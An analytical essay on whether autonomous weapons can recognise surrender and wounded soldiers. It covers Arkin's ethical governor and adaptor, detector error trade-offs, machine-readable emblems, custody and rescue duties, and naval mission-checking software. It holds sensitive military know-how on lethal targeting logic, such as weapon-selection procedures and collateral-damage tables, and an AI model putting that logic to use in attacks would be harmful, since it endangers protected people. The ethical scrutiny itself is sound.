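Soldiers under artillery fire may raise their hands while a shell is in the air, and the gunner cannot call it back. Few people would blame him if he had no reason to expect a surrender when he fired. An autonomous drone that circles for hours gives soldiers much more time to surrender after launch. If each soldier in a trench had a constant 1% chance per hour of deciding to surrender (an invented figure), the chance that a given soldier surrenders would be about 1 in 18,000 during a shell's 20-second flight and 1 − e^(−0.06), or about 5.8%, during six hours under the drone. The drone's users can therefore foresee that some of the people it encounters will have surrendered since they launched it.

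The ICRC reasons similarly but reaches a stricter conclusion. It treats an attack with an autonomous weapon as beginning when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last moment at which a human can assess whether the attack is lawful. The users must then account for every strike the weapon might make and for all reasonably foreseeable changes of circumstances. They can do this for an incoming missile, whose legal status will not change, but hardly for soldiers, who may become protected at any moment by being wounded or surrendering. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which using such weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violating the law. Militaries generally use autonomous weapons against objects, such as missiles, radars and warships, although mines are a major exception.

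Using a weapon that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity may also breach the ban on denying quarter, which prohibits fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The risk is greatest with swarms. If several drones select targets in the same trench and none can recognise when someone is wounded, a later drone may kill people an earlier one has disabled.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) answers the objection that autonomous weapons cannot read the subtle cues of surrender, and presents modern systems as a step towards less brutal warfare despite their "very real limitations". Defenders of these weapons can fairly demand a comparison with human soldiers, who also miss surrenders when they are frightened, exhausted or far away. If a machine missed fewer, its imperfection would be a weak reason to prefer the soldier. But the comparison must use the same conditions,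 so a remote operator who can pause, zoom in and ask the person to lie down is a better benchmark for a robot than a rifleman under fire.

### Misses and false alarms

A surrender detector can miss someone who is surrendering or raise a false alarm by flagging someone who is still fighting. In an invented example, an autonomous robot encounters 1,000 enemy soldiers, of whom 100 are surrendering. Its detector recognises 95% of the surrenders and wrongly flags 10% of the soldiers who are still fighting.

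| | Detector flags surrender | Detector does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrendering | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Still fighting | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 185 | 815 | 1,000 |

Only 95 of the 185 flagged soldiers, about 51%, are really surrendering. It would still be a serious mistake for a commander to tell his staff to ignore the detector because about half its flags are wrong, since that would expose all 95 to attack. The robot may also kill the 5 surrendering soldiers the detector missed, and nobody may ever learn that they had surrendered.

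Most detectors produce a score, and the threshold determines how high the score must be before the robot treats someone as surrendering. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold raises detection to 99% but also raises the false-alarm rate to 30%. The robot now misses 1 surrender instead of 5 and wrongly holds fire on 270 soldiers instead of 90. It spares 4 more people but raises 180 more false alarms, or 45 for each additional person spared. The lower threshold is better if killing a surrendering soldier is more than 45 times as bad as wrongly holding fire on one who is still fighting.

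Decision theory gives a general rule. Let q be the probability that a person is surrendering, M the cost of attacking someone who is, and F the cost of wrongly holding fire. Holding fire has the lower expected cost when:

q > F / (M + F)

If M is 100 times F, the robot should hold fire whenever q exceeds about 1%. In the original example, a soldier the detector has not flagged still has a 0.6% chance (5 in 815) of surrendering, so the rule permits an attack. If M is 200 times F, the limit falls to 0.5% and the rule forbids attacking anyone in the group, even the soldiers who were not flagged, because the detector is not accurate enough.

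F depends on who is in danger. A robot that holds fire while alone usually risks only itself, but one covering a medical team may put the medics at risk. The law sets no values for M and F, and Article 41 prohibits attacking a recognisably surrendering soldier even if the trade-off seems worthwhile. The calculation is useful only when there is genuine doubt. A robot in doubt often has better options than firing or ignoring the man, such as backing away, looking again from another angle or asking an operator.

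If the robot looked twice and held fire whenever either look indicated surrender, misses would fall from 5 in 100 to 0.25 in 100 and false alarms would rise from 90 to 171, assuming the errors were independent. The real improvement would be smaller, because smoke that hid a man's hands the first time will often hide them again.

Any published detection rate also needs details of the distance, light, clothing and posture tested. Small trials are weak evidence of reliability, because a detector that recognises all 60 staged surrenders in a trial could still miss about 5% of real ones, even if the real ones were exactly like the staged ones.

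### Feigned surrender

Some soldiers pretend to surrender so they can attack. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way. A fake surrender differs from an ordinary false alarm because the soldier deliberately gives the same signs as someone who is really surrendering. Suppose 20 of the 900 soldiers who are still fighting fake a surrender. A detector that relies on gestures will flag about 19 of them, just as it flags 95% of genuine surrenders. Changing the threshold cannot separate the two groups because their scores are the same.

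Human captors have a strong reason to be suspicious, since a man with a hidden grenade can kill whoever searches him. According to Antena 3, Fedorishin argues that robots have an advantage here because a surrendering soldier who attacks one can at worst destroy some metal. A robot can therefore tolerate more feigned surrenders than a soldier can, and should hold fire on weaker evidence of surrender. It can stay at a distance and ask the man to open his jacket, put down his pack and walk to a place where troops can search him safely.

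The software's response after a trick may be the worse danger. One of the robots in Briggs's story stops accepting anything its operator says as true once it detects an unethical order. Honest users then find it unusable, because a person who has merely confused two towers cannot explain the mistake to it. An armed robot that treated every raised hand as a trap after one ambush could not accept a surrender. Soldiers who sincerely tried to surrender would suffer for someone else's deception, and their comrades would have less reason to surrender.

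### Software that can only withhold an attack

The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have made a narrower proposal, called minimally-just AI. Their software would recognise protected people and objects, such as a soldier who is plainly surrendering or a hospital marked with a red cross, and withhold attacks on them. It would not choose targets. A person could still do that, with the software as a last check. Hard cases matter less under this approach, because recognising a large red cross on a roof is much easier than deciding whether a man in civilian clothes is taking part in hostilities, and a weapon that avoids only the obvious mistakes would still save lives.

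If nothing else changes, adding such a veto can only reduce attacks on protected people. The first objection is that staff may come to trust the software and check less carefully. Suppose human checks alone miss 10 surrenders in 100, and the software alone would miss 20. Together they miss 2, if their errors are independent. But if staff stop checking, the software misses 20, twice as many as the staff missed without it. With these figures, the veto makes matters worse once human checks miss more than half of all surrenders.

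An enemy can also exploit the veto by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. A human override would deal with this, but it would also let an impatient commander switch off the protection for a real ambulance. A missile that aborts its attack still has to come down somewhere, and if it swerves away from a clinic it may hit the house next door.

The absence of a veto under this proposal is easy to misunderstand. It means only that the software has found no sign it recognises. An unconscious soldier in a ditch displays no sign at all, so an operator who treated the absence of a veto as clearance would put him at greater risk. The veto is worth adding to the checks the law already requires, but it cannot replace any of them. The design of the ethical governor determines how such a check fits into the rest of a robot's control software.

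### Emblems that machines can read

A veto works best where protected people and objects carry a standard sign. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal have fixed shapes and mark medical staff, vehicles and buildings. Annex I to Additional Protocol I already allows emblems made of materials that technical instruments can detect, and recommends black primer under the red paint to help infrared equipment detect the emblem. It also provides for radio and electronic identification signals and a flashing blue light for medical aircraft.

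In 2022 the ICRC published a study of a digital emblem that would mark the computers and data of hospitals and relief organisations, so that someone conducting a cyber operation could recognise them as protected. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, later formed a working group on digital emblems. A ground robot would need something else to recognise a stretcher-bearer, such as a radio tag on his vest, because such an emblem identifies a server.

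A tag could carry a cryptographic signature, which would make it much harder to forge than a painted cross. The signature would show who issued the tag, but not whether a soldier had stolen it or whether the ambulance using it was also carrying mortar shells. A radio signal can also reveal a medical team's position to an enemy who does not respect the emblem, so medics would need to be able to turn it off. They would still be legally protected with the signal off, because the emblem shows protected status but does not create it. A robot must therefore never treat a missing tag as evidence that someone is a lawful target.

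Fighters who become hors de combat are harder to mark as protected. A rifleman has no right to wear the medical emblem before he is wounded, and afterwards he may be unable to put on any marker. An army could issue surrender beacons, but few commanders would want to, and a soldier whose own side punishes surrender might not dare to carry one.

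## The ethical governor: checking a lethal action before it is taken

Recognising a surrender protects people only if the result reaches the software that controls the weapon. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a component for this purpose and called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe limits. It sits between the software that chooses the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries it out. The software can propose any attack, and the governor allows it, changes it or blocks it.

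Arkin's laboratory built a prototype in 2009 with US Army funding. It controlled a simulated drone that hunted groups of enemy soldiers and vehicles. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes a slightly later version.

### Evidence and constraint records

The governor takes four inputs: the proposed action, data from the robot's sensors, a stored set of constraints, and intelligence from a military network. The sensor data include a class for each possible target, such as "combatant", and a certainty λ. Before the mission, staff set a threshold τ that λ has to reach.

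An evidence generator turns these data into logical statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone", and posts them to a shared list called a blackboard. It rebuilds the list each time the robot proposes an action. The governor then compares the statements with its constraints. The record for one constraint looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
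| Activity | Active |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | A ban on attacking cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

"Discriminated" means the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Another field sorts constraints by principle, such as proportionality, but only to set the order of processing. The design keeps the laws of war in long-term memory, where any change needs two-key permission. The rules of engagement, a force's own orders about when to fire, are in short-term memory because they differ between missions.

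A rule protecting people who surrender could have the form TargetDiscriminated AND TargetHasSurrendered. If the robot missed a surrender, this prohibition would presumably evaluate to false and the governor would not block the attack, so the robot's users depend heavily on λ and τ to handle uncertainty.

### Why an attack needs an obligation

The governor tests prohibitions and obligations differently. Every active prohibition has to come out false, while one true obligation is enough. Together with the other checks, this gives the following condition for an attack ρ:

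fire(ρ) only if λ ≥ τ ∧ no prohibition is true ∧ at least one obligation is true ∧ ρ is proportionate

In standard deontic logic, anything that is not forbidden is permissible. Arkin's design is stricter about killing. It permits a lethal attack only if the attack is not forbidden and at least one rule of engagement requires it. One such rule in the prototype required the robot to engage enemy convoys.

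The extra test is useful because no list of prohibitions is likely to be complete. If the engineers forgot to prohibit attacks on some protected group, a governor that checked only prohibitions would allow those attacks. Arkin's governor would still block them unless a rule of engagement required them, and with no rules loaded it would never let the robot fire. But broad obligations weaken this protection. If the robot were ordered to engage everyone in a kill zone, an attack on a farmer there whom it mistook for a fighter would pass the test.

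The design can encode an obligation to kill but not a mere permission, such as the one in Article 42 of the Third Geneva Convention for extreme cases of escape. If the rules of engagement do not oblige the robot to shoot escaping prisoners, the governor blocks every such shot, which is a good result. A commander who wanted to allow such shots would have to enter them as an obligation, and the robot could then fire in every case that met the conditions.

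### The procedure step by step

1. Confirm that the robot has authority to use lethal force, that military necessity exists and that someone has accepted responsibility. The remaining steps run only while all three hold.
2. Receive the proposed attack and rebuild the list of evidence.
3. Compare λ with τ. If the certainty is too low, do not fire. The robot may look for more evidence.
4. Test every active prohibition. If one is true, block the attack. If a previously identified target has surrendered or is wounded, reclassify him as a non-combatant and notify friendly forces to take him prisoner. Otherwise report the violation and plan again.
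5. Test the obligations. If none is true, do not fire.
6. Select the most effective weapon. Examine each release position from which it would destroy the target, discard any that would violate a prohibition, and keep the one with the least expected "carnage", a measure that combines casualties and damage to buildings.
7. Compare the expected harm with the limit for this target. If it is too high, or if no lawful position exists, repeat step 6 with a less effective weapon.
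8. If no weapon passes, do not fire. Otherwise use the selected weapon from the selected position.

The limit in step 7 comes from a table that people write in advance. In the prototype, which used hypothetical values, a target at military necessity level 1 justified no collateral damage, level 2 justified low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium damage, and level 5 high damage.

The first printed version of the main loop had no branch for the failure in step 8. It went straight from the proportionality calculation to the attack, although the accompanying text required the governor to block the attack in that case. Arkin and colleagues' later version includes the missing branch.

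### Two simulated missions

In the demonstrations, the behavioural software proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor. In one mission, loosely based on a real event, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a kill zone. The software counted the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the blackboard recorded that the soldiers were near one. The prohibition therefore applied, and the governor blocked the attack and passed on the reason so that the human commander could be told.

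In the other mission, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No rule prohibited the attack as a whole, and the rule about convoys required it. The software rejected positions from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It then found a position from which the bomb would damage neither building but might kill the people in the taxi, and accepted it because the table allowed limited harm for this target.

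The weapon figures make that result less reassuring. The bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could harm non-combatants within 2,000 feet (about 610 metres). The drone also carried a Hellfire missile, with a 20% chance of destroying the convoy and a harm radius of 20 feet (about 6 metres). The printed procedure starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one whose harm is acceptable, so it never checked whether the missile would have spared the taxi.

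This seems to fall short of double intention, a principle Arkin and colleagues adopt from the philosopher Michael Walzer. It requires an attacker to reduce civilian casualties as far as possible, not merely to tolerate those he doesn't intend. A search that compared all the weapons would fit the principle better, though somebody would still have to decide how much a lower chance of success matters.

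The demonstrations tested whether the software applied its rules correctly to facts that the simulation provided. They did not test whether a robot could find those facts on a battlefield, and neither mission involved a surrender or a wounded soldier. Arkin and colleagues concede that machines cannot yet identify targets accurately enough in most situations, although they believe machines can eventually exceed human performance. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers who hand such work to the Defense Department get "little or no feedback", so he could not say whether the department would use the design.

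### Arkin's case from human misconduct

Arkin assumes in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that people will go on fighting wars, so he compares robots with the soldiers who would otherwise be there. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he does not expect robots to behave perfectly, but he is convinced that they can behave better than human soldiers.

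Arkin gives several reasons. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. Soldiers who have lost friends sometimes take revenge on people who had nothing to do with it, and a robot need not have that motive. People under stress also tend to fit new information to what they already expect, and Arkin thinks this is part of why the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot could also have better sensors, combine information faster and report crimes by the soldiers around it.

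Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006 as evidence about soldiers. The Sun Journal reports that 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines received the ethics questions, and it also gives the survey's exact figures on torture.

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
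| Torture should be allowed to gather important information | 36% | 39% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |

Seventeen percent also agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and about 10% reported mistreating non-combatants or damaging property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreatment.

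The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, replied that the troops were not acting on these attitudes and credited their leaders and training (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). Her reply is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted mistreatment. But that figure includes theft and property damage as well as hitting and kicking, so it does not show how many troops attacked anyone.

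The reporting figures probably matter most for detainees. If about half of a prisoner's guards would not report a comrade for injuring him, a robot that recorded everything at the collection point could prevent abuse. The robot would not need a weapon, so this part of Arkin's case is useful even to people who reject armed robots.

### Whether machines would do better

*Robots and Respect*, a review of the ethics of autonomous weapons, presents much of the literature as two rounds of debate between Arkin and his critics. One serious objection is that people make the difficult judgements before the governor starts to calculate. They choose the certainty threshold, rate the target's military necessity, write the table of acceptable harm and decide which attacks are obligatory. If an officer rates a target 5 instead of 2, the governor permits an attack with high collateral damage that it would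 otherwise forbid, even though the law and the scene are the same.

Calm people in an office will often choose these values more carefully than a frightened soldier would, and the values will be on record. But a rating set in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon, for instance if the convoy has broken down and its crew wants to surrender.

Another objection is that human misconduct doesn't show that a robot would do better. Suppose, using invented figures, that soldiers wrongly shoot 10 of every 1,000 people who try to surrender to them, 6 out of fear or anger and 4 by mistake. A robot without fear or anger would do better only if it shot fewer than 10 by mistake. If it failed to recognize 5% of surrenders and attacked everyone it missed, it would shoot 50. The survey shows that soldiers' conduct could improve, but it doesn't measure how often a machine would be wrong.

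Arkin lists many causes of atrocities besides emotion, including unclear orders, pressure for a high body count, and the deliberate killing of civilians to help the war effort. A robot would not invent such a policy, but it could carry one out if commanders wrote it into the rules.

Soldiers also sometimes hold back when they could kill. Arkin cites a much-disputed US Army finding from the Second World War that only 15% of 400 men interviewed had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, although 80% had the chance. He treats this as a sign that soldiers lacked an "offensive spirit". The same reluctance may have saved some men who were trying to surrender, and a robot would hold back in this way only if someone programmed it to.

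### Restricting weapons after unexpected harm

Arkin's laboratory also built an ethical adaptor, which changes the robot's later behaviour after something has gone wrong. It uses a number modelled on guilt, but Arkin and colleagues explain that this does not mean the robot feels anything.

After firing, the robot compares the harm it observes with its earlier estimate, and the number rises if the harm is significantly worse. Criticism from an operator can also raise it. The increase is:

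a × (σ₁n₁ + σ₂n₂ + σ₃n₃ + σ₄n₄ + b − θ)

- n₁ is the number of friendly casualties, with a weight σ₁ of infinity.
- n₂ is the number of non-combatant casualties, with a weight σ₂ of 1.
- n₃ measures how far non-combatant casualties exceed what the target's military necessity allows, with a weight σ₃ of 50.
- n₄ is the corresponding measure for damage to civilian buildings, with a weight σ₄ of 25.
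- b represents criticism from the operator, and θ is a guilt threshold for the robot.
- a depends on the mission's importance. It is 1 for low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

In the worked example, a robotic helicopter drops a bomb and expects no civilian harm. Ground troops then find two dead non-combatants, and the robot detects a badly damaged building. Each kind of harm is one level worse than the estimate, so n₃ and n₄ are both 1. The mission has medium necessity, and the example leaves out b and θ:

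0.75 × (0 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

This exceeds the limit for the most destructive class of weapons, so the adaptor disables the bombs. The helicopter attacks a second target with missiles and again kills more non-combatants than expected. The total reaches the maximum of 100, so the adaptor disables every weapon until a review after the mission, unless an operator overrides it. The helicopter may still carry out surveillance.

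Arkin and colleagues chose the weights arbitrarily and do not recommend them for real missions, but the calculation shows that the adaptor mostly penalises errors in the estimate. The two deaths contribute only 1.5 points, and the errors contribute the other 56.25. If the robot had predicted the deaths and the damage, and the table had allowed them, the total would have risen by only 1.5. A robot could therefore kill many civilians without losing a weapon if it predicted their deaths correctly and the table permitted them.

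The scaling factor has a similar effect. In a mission of high necessity, the same attack would add 38.5 points, so the robot would reach 100 after three such attacks instead of two. The adaptor also depends on someone noticing the victims. If rubble hides the bodies and nobody reports them, those deaths add no points.

### Why the governor does not cover custody

When the governor blocks an attack, its simplest output is the null response, which means the robot does not fire. A robot that wrongly holds fire can often try again, while nobody can undo a wrongful killing, so the null response is a sensible default for a weapon, but it is not a safe default for looking after a prisoner.

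Suppose a soldier surrenders to a robot. The governor blocks any attack, reclassifies him and notifies friendly troops, but shelling keeps them away. The algorithm does not require the robot to check whether anyone has come, and it has no step for giving him water or finding him shelter. Two days later he may be dying of thirst, and the governor will have recorded no violation.

The adaptor would not respond either, unless an operator criticised the robot, because its self-assessment begins only when the robot fires. The notice to take him prisoner is part of a loop that runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, so a robot that had lost this authority might not send the notice if its programmers followed the printed algorithm exactly.

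Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war shows compassion for civilians and the wounded, because those laws already contain much of it. But the laws also require people to collect and treat the wounded, whereas the governor only checks attacks. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to extend the work on guilt to compassion, mainly for robots that care for children or old people.

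A governor for custody would need several additions:

- **A custody record.** The robot would open one when it accepts a surrender and store the time, the prisoner's location, any wounds and his last drink.
- **Obligations that start actions.** In Arkin's design, an obligation only lets through an attack that other software has already proposed. A duty to bring water has to create a task when the time comes.
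- **A stricter test for care.** One true obligation is enough to allow an attack, but a guard has to fulfil every duty to every prisoner. Giving one of forty prisoners water must not count as success.
- **Checks on non-lethal harm.** The governor examines only lethal actions, so it would not stop a robot from tightening a restraint until the prisoner's hand went numb.
- **A fallback for each duty.** If the robot cannot bring water, it has to alert someone who can. If nobody can evacuate the prisoner, a person must decide whether to release him with precautions for his safety.
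- **A handover.** The robot should keep the record open until a named person has accepted responsibility for the prisoner.
- **An outside alarm.** If the robot breaks down, another system has to notice that it has stopped reporting.

After most faults, the safe state for an armed guard robot would be to keep caring for detainees with its weapon disabled. If the fault also prevents it from providing care, someone else has to provide it.

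### Later checks at run time

Some recent designs still default to inaction. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a language model trained to estimate the probability that a written task description is ethically unsafe. Software converts this probability into a risk score, and if the score reaches a threshold, a simulated robot arm moves to a safe pose instead of doing the task. An arm that was pressing a dressing onto a wound would therefore let go, which could harm the patient.

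The formula adds 0.6 times the probability of an unsafe action, 0.2 times a measure of uncertainty and 0.2 times the variance of the model's two probabilities. The last two terms nearly cancel out, because variance is high when uncertainty is low. Together they add between 0.05 and 0.10 whatever the model predicts, so uncertainty barely changes the score. The model missed 419 of 1,285 unsafe descriptions (about a third) and wrongly flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones. The system would be a poor safeguard for prisoners, even if someone described every task accurately in words.

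*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes judging a robot's behaviour over time, because governors usually assess single actions or short plans. Its method adds up deviations from acceptable behaviour in a running total called mechanical guilt, which people can audit as the robot works. The method could suit cases of neglect, but only if the designers counted missed duties as deviations. For example, leaving a prisoner without water may be harmless for one hour but may kill him after forty-eight.

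The software in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* is the closest match to the additions above. It carries out SLEEC rules with deadlines and fallbacks. It monitors the robot's surroundings, determines which obligations apply and sends the robot the resulting tasks, which override earlier plans. A care robot can therefore receive a task it never proposed. For instance, if a diabetic patient sleeps through a meal, the robot must gently wake him within five minutes or alert a nurse, with exceptions for REM sleep and for a risk of low blood sugar.

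The software produced the expected obligations in all 750 test cases. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for bringing food or water. The researchers simulated what the robot perceived and derived the expected obligations from the rules the software used. The tests show that the software followed its rules, but not that the rules were complete or that a robot would notice a patient in trouble.

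The researchers leave severe physical problems during exercise to the robot's ordinary mission software rather than the ethical rules. A developer adapting the system for prisoners would have to make sure that this software could respond to a man who was bleeding to death.

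## Rescue robots and the duty to help

A guard robot that finds a prisoner bleeding to death has to do something for him within minutes. A duty to help needs several parts that a duty to refrain can do without:

- a trigger, such as blood in a camera image or a call for help;
- a search for means, since a robot without a bandage could still call a medic or talk another prisoner through pressing on the wound;
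- a deadline, after which the help is useless;
- a rule for choosing among people when the robot cannot reach all of them in time.

The search makes the logic different. Let p be the person, π a plan the robot could carry out, and d the deadline:

- Refrain: for every π, carriesOut(π) → ¬harms(π, p)
- Help: if some π satisfies feasible(π) ∧ finish(π) ≤ d ∧ saves(π, p), the robot must carry out one such π

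The robot can obey the prohibition by checking only the plan it is about to use, but to show that it has no duty to help, it would have to rule out every possible plan. A robot that barely searches will find no plan and, if the engineer has encoded the duty carelessly, will conclude that it has no duty. The robot must therefore also have a duty to search, and someone has to decide how long it may search before it acts on the best plan it has found or calls a person.

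### A mission language for rescue

The Ethical Control project at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, writes rescue orders that both officers and machines can read. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes four naval missions. In the first two, an uncrewed vehicle looks after a sailor who has fallen overboard and tracks a drifting lifeboat. In the other two, it defends a merchant ship against pirates and responds to a false warship signal coming from a hospital ship.

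The project does not use general artificial intelligence for top-level decisions, because its behaviour is too unpredictable for officers to take responsibility for it. An officer instead approves a plan that he understands. The plan is in Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), which describes a mission as a list of goals. A goal can have a task, an area and a time allowance, and the order names the next goal for each of three outcomes:

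- success, when the robot has achieved the goal;
- failure, when it cannot achieve the goal;
- exception, when continuing would violate a constraint or something unexpected has happened.

Failures and exceptions often need different responses. A drone that cannot find a sailor should widen its search, but one about to cross the path of a rescue helicopter should pull back.

The small number of outcomes makes a mission easier to check. The school's first underwater vehicle, Phoenix, used predicate logic for top-level control in the 1990s, and the researchers found they could not, in general, prove such control correct. For its successor, Aries, they used a finite set of states and checked every possible outcome. Neither vehicle had ethical constraints. Bringsjord's group wants a robot to prove that an action is permissible just before taking it, whereas the Monterey group does most of the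 checking before launch, when an officer still has time to read the result.

### Checking an order before launch

The first check covers form. AVCL is written in XML, a standard format for structured data, so ordinary software can detect a missing field or a word where a number belongs. Other software then translates the order into three-part statements, such as "Goal2 hasNextOnFailure Goal3" in the Naval Postgraduate School's version of the overboard mission.

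Next, a program called a reasoner compares the statements with the Mission Execution Ontology. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them. The Naval Postgraduate School has published this one, which covers missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. A constraint on a mission applies to all its goals, and a vehicle can identify a constraint only if one of its features can measure the condition. Analysts can also query the mission, for example to list what follows each goal. The last step is a simulation.

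Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) claim in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* that the ontology can be used to prove before launch that the vehicles can achieve every goal and that no possible course of the mission violates a constraint. They assume that the robot can recognise an imminent violation and that the plan has already settled any conflict between ethical priorities. The proof would still succeed if an engineer wrongly declared that a camera can detect a swimmer at night.

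In *Reasoning and querying examples using Protégé tool with transformed AVCL missions*, Blais and Brutzman (2020) ran the reasoner on the pirate mission and found two goals that each led directly back to themselves, which the ontology forbids. Their other checks had missed both errors.

Omissions are harder to find because the ontology's language, OWL, treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. Every goal should have an end condition, but Blais and Brutzman queried the overboard mission and found that none of its goals had one. This is not a contradiction in OWL, because an end condition might exist that nobody has written down. A missing rule against endangering swimmers would go undetected for the same reason. To catch it, someone would have to write a query for each constraint a mission needs, such as "list every goal that brings the robot near a person and has no speed limit".

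Small differences in naming can also prevent the check from working. The published ontology calls the branch after a success "hasNextGoalOnSuccess", while the mission file calls it "hasNextOnSuccess". A reasoner given both files would treat the names as unrelated, so it could not apply the ban on goals that follow themselves.

### One rescue from order to completion

Brutzman (2019), in *SailorOverboard.xml*, sets out the order for a rescue drone in eight goals:

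| Goal | Task | Time allowed | After success | After failure | After exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Launch | 5 minutes | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | Go to the sailor's best known position | 100 minutes | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | Search for the sailor and mark the place with dye | 100 minutes | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | Track the sailor until he is safe | 100 minutes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Return for recovery | 100 minutes | 6 | 7 | 8 |
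| 6 | Halt: final success state | 100 minutes | – | – | – |
| 7 | Halt and deploy a beacon: final failure state | 100 minutes | – | – | – |
| 8 | Halt and await orders: final exception state | 100 minutes | – | – | – |

Suppose a lookout sees a sailor fall from the deck. The crew launches the drone (goal 1), which flies to his last known position but does not find him because the current has moved him (goal 2 fails). It searches, finds him and marks the water (goal 3). It stays with him while a boat crew pulls him out (goal 4), then returns to the ship (goal 5) and halts (goal 6). In their slides *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman and Blais (2020) explain that a supervisor can order the drone to stand off if it gets in the way, take manual control, or speak to the sailor through a loudspeaker.

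The table allows 29 sequences of outcomes, few enough for a person to check them all. Nine end in the "final success state", but only two of those include tracking the sailor until he is safe. In the other seven, the drone never finds him, loses him or breaks off, but still reaches the success state because it gets back to the ship. The branches after goal 4 are the weakest part of the order. If the drone loses sight of the sailor while tracking him, it flies home instead of searching again.

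This may be tolerable next to a ship whose crew is watching and has its own boats. For a robot working alone, the order would need to treat the robot's return and the person's safety as separate results. The robot should leave only when the person is safe, somebody else has taken over, or a human has released it.

The order also contains no formal constraint. Its one ethical limit, that the drone should not interfere with the rescue, appears in a description written for human readers, so the software cannot enforce it. Most of the coordinates are placeholders. The launch area has real coordinates, but by the usual convention its positive longitude puts it in the Yellow Sea, while a comment next to it gives a position in Monterey. The longitude passes the XML check because it is within the valid range.

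The tests so far have covered the logic of the plan more than the rescue. Brutzman and colleagues had people step through a simulation of the mission, using programs in Prolog and Common Lisp. In a console log from the Naval Postgraduate School, the program prints each order and a person types whether it succeeded, failed or was aborted, so no sensor had to find anyone. The group has also laid out the mission in its simulation software, but in 2020 it said all four missions still needed demonstrations of the full method. Brutzman was still correcting the order of the steps in June 2022 (*corrected mission sequence, see diagnostic analysis in teams chat*).

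### A robot that simulates what will happen

A fixed plan helps only with emergencies that somebody foresaw. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory has instead tried having the robot predict what will happen to a person under each of its options. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes an experiment with two humanoid Nao robots, the model that played Robert. One ran the ethical software and the other stood in for a human. The robots moved around a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two marked places, A and B, one of which the researchers declared dangerous.

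About once a second, the software went through these steps:

1. It inferred where the "human" was going from the direction of its gaze.
2. It listed up to five places the robot could go, namely A, B and three points on the human's predicted path. It dropped any that the human would reach first.
3. It simulated each option, assuming that both robots walked in straight lines and stopped if they came within half a metre of each other.
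4. It scored the predicted results and redirected the robot if the best option led the next by at least 0.2.

The safety of the human or the robot depends on its final distance from the danger, x, in metres:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.25)))

The scoring was meant to implement Asimov's three laws, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's survival third. Safety is about 0.08 at the dangerous spot and 0.92 half a metre away. If the human's predicted safety is 0.75 or lower, which means the human would end up within about 36 centimetres of the danger, the option's score is simply that number. Above 0.75, the score depends instead on whether the robot obeys its orders and on its own safety, with obedience counting for more.

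The four experiments tested this order:

- **Self-preservation.** The robot was heading for the dangerous place B, with no order and the human standing still. It turned away and went to A.
- **Obedience.** The human ordered it to go to the dangerous place B, and it went.
- **Rescue.** The human walked towards danger at A. The robot blocked its path, going closer to the danger than the human did, and then continued to B.
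- **Rescue against orders.** The human ordered the robot to go to B and then walked towards danger at A. The robot blocked the human first and carried out the order afterwards.

The robot did what the researchers wanted, and the same code produced all four results. In the third experiment, the robot had no rule such as "intercept anyone walking towards A". It found a way to help by comparing options, and a duty to help requires this kind of search.

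The conditions were very favourable, however. Four overhead cameras tracked both robots, the rescuer could walk more than twice as fast as the human, and the software already contained the location of the danger. The rescuer could help only by standing in the human's way, and the human would always stop. A wounded man needs other kinds of help, and the software would need a model of his body to predict which would work.

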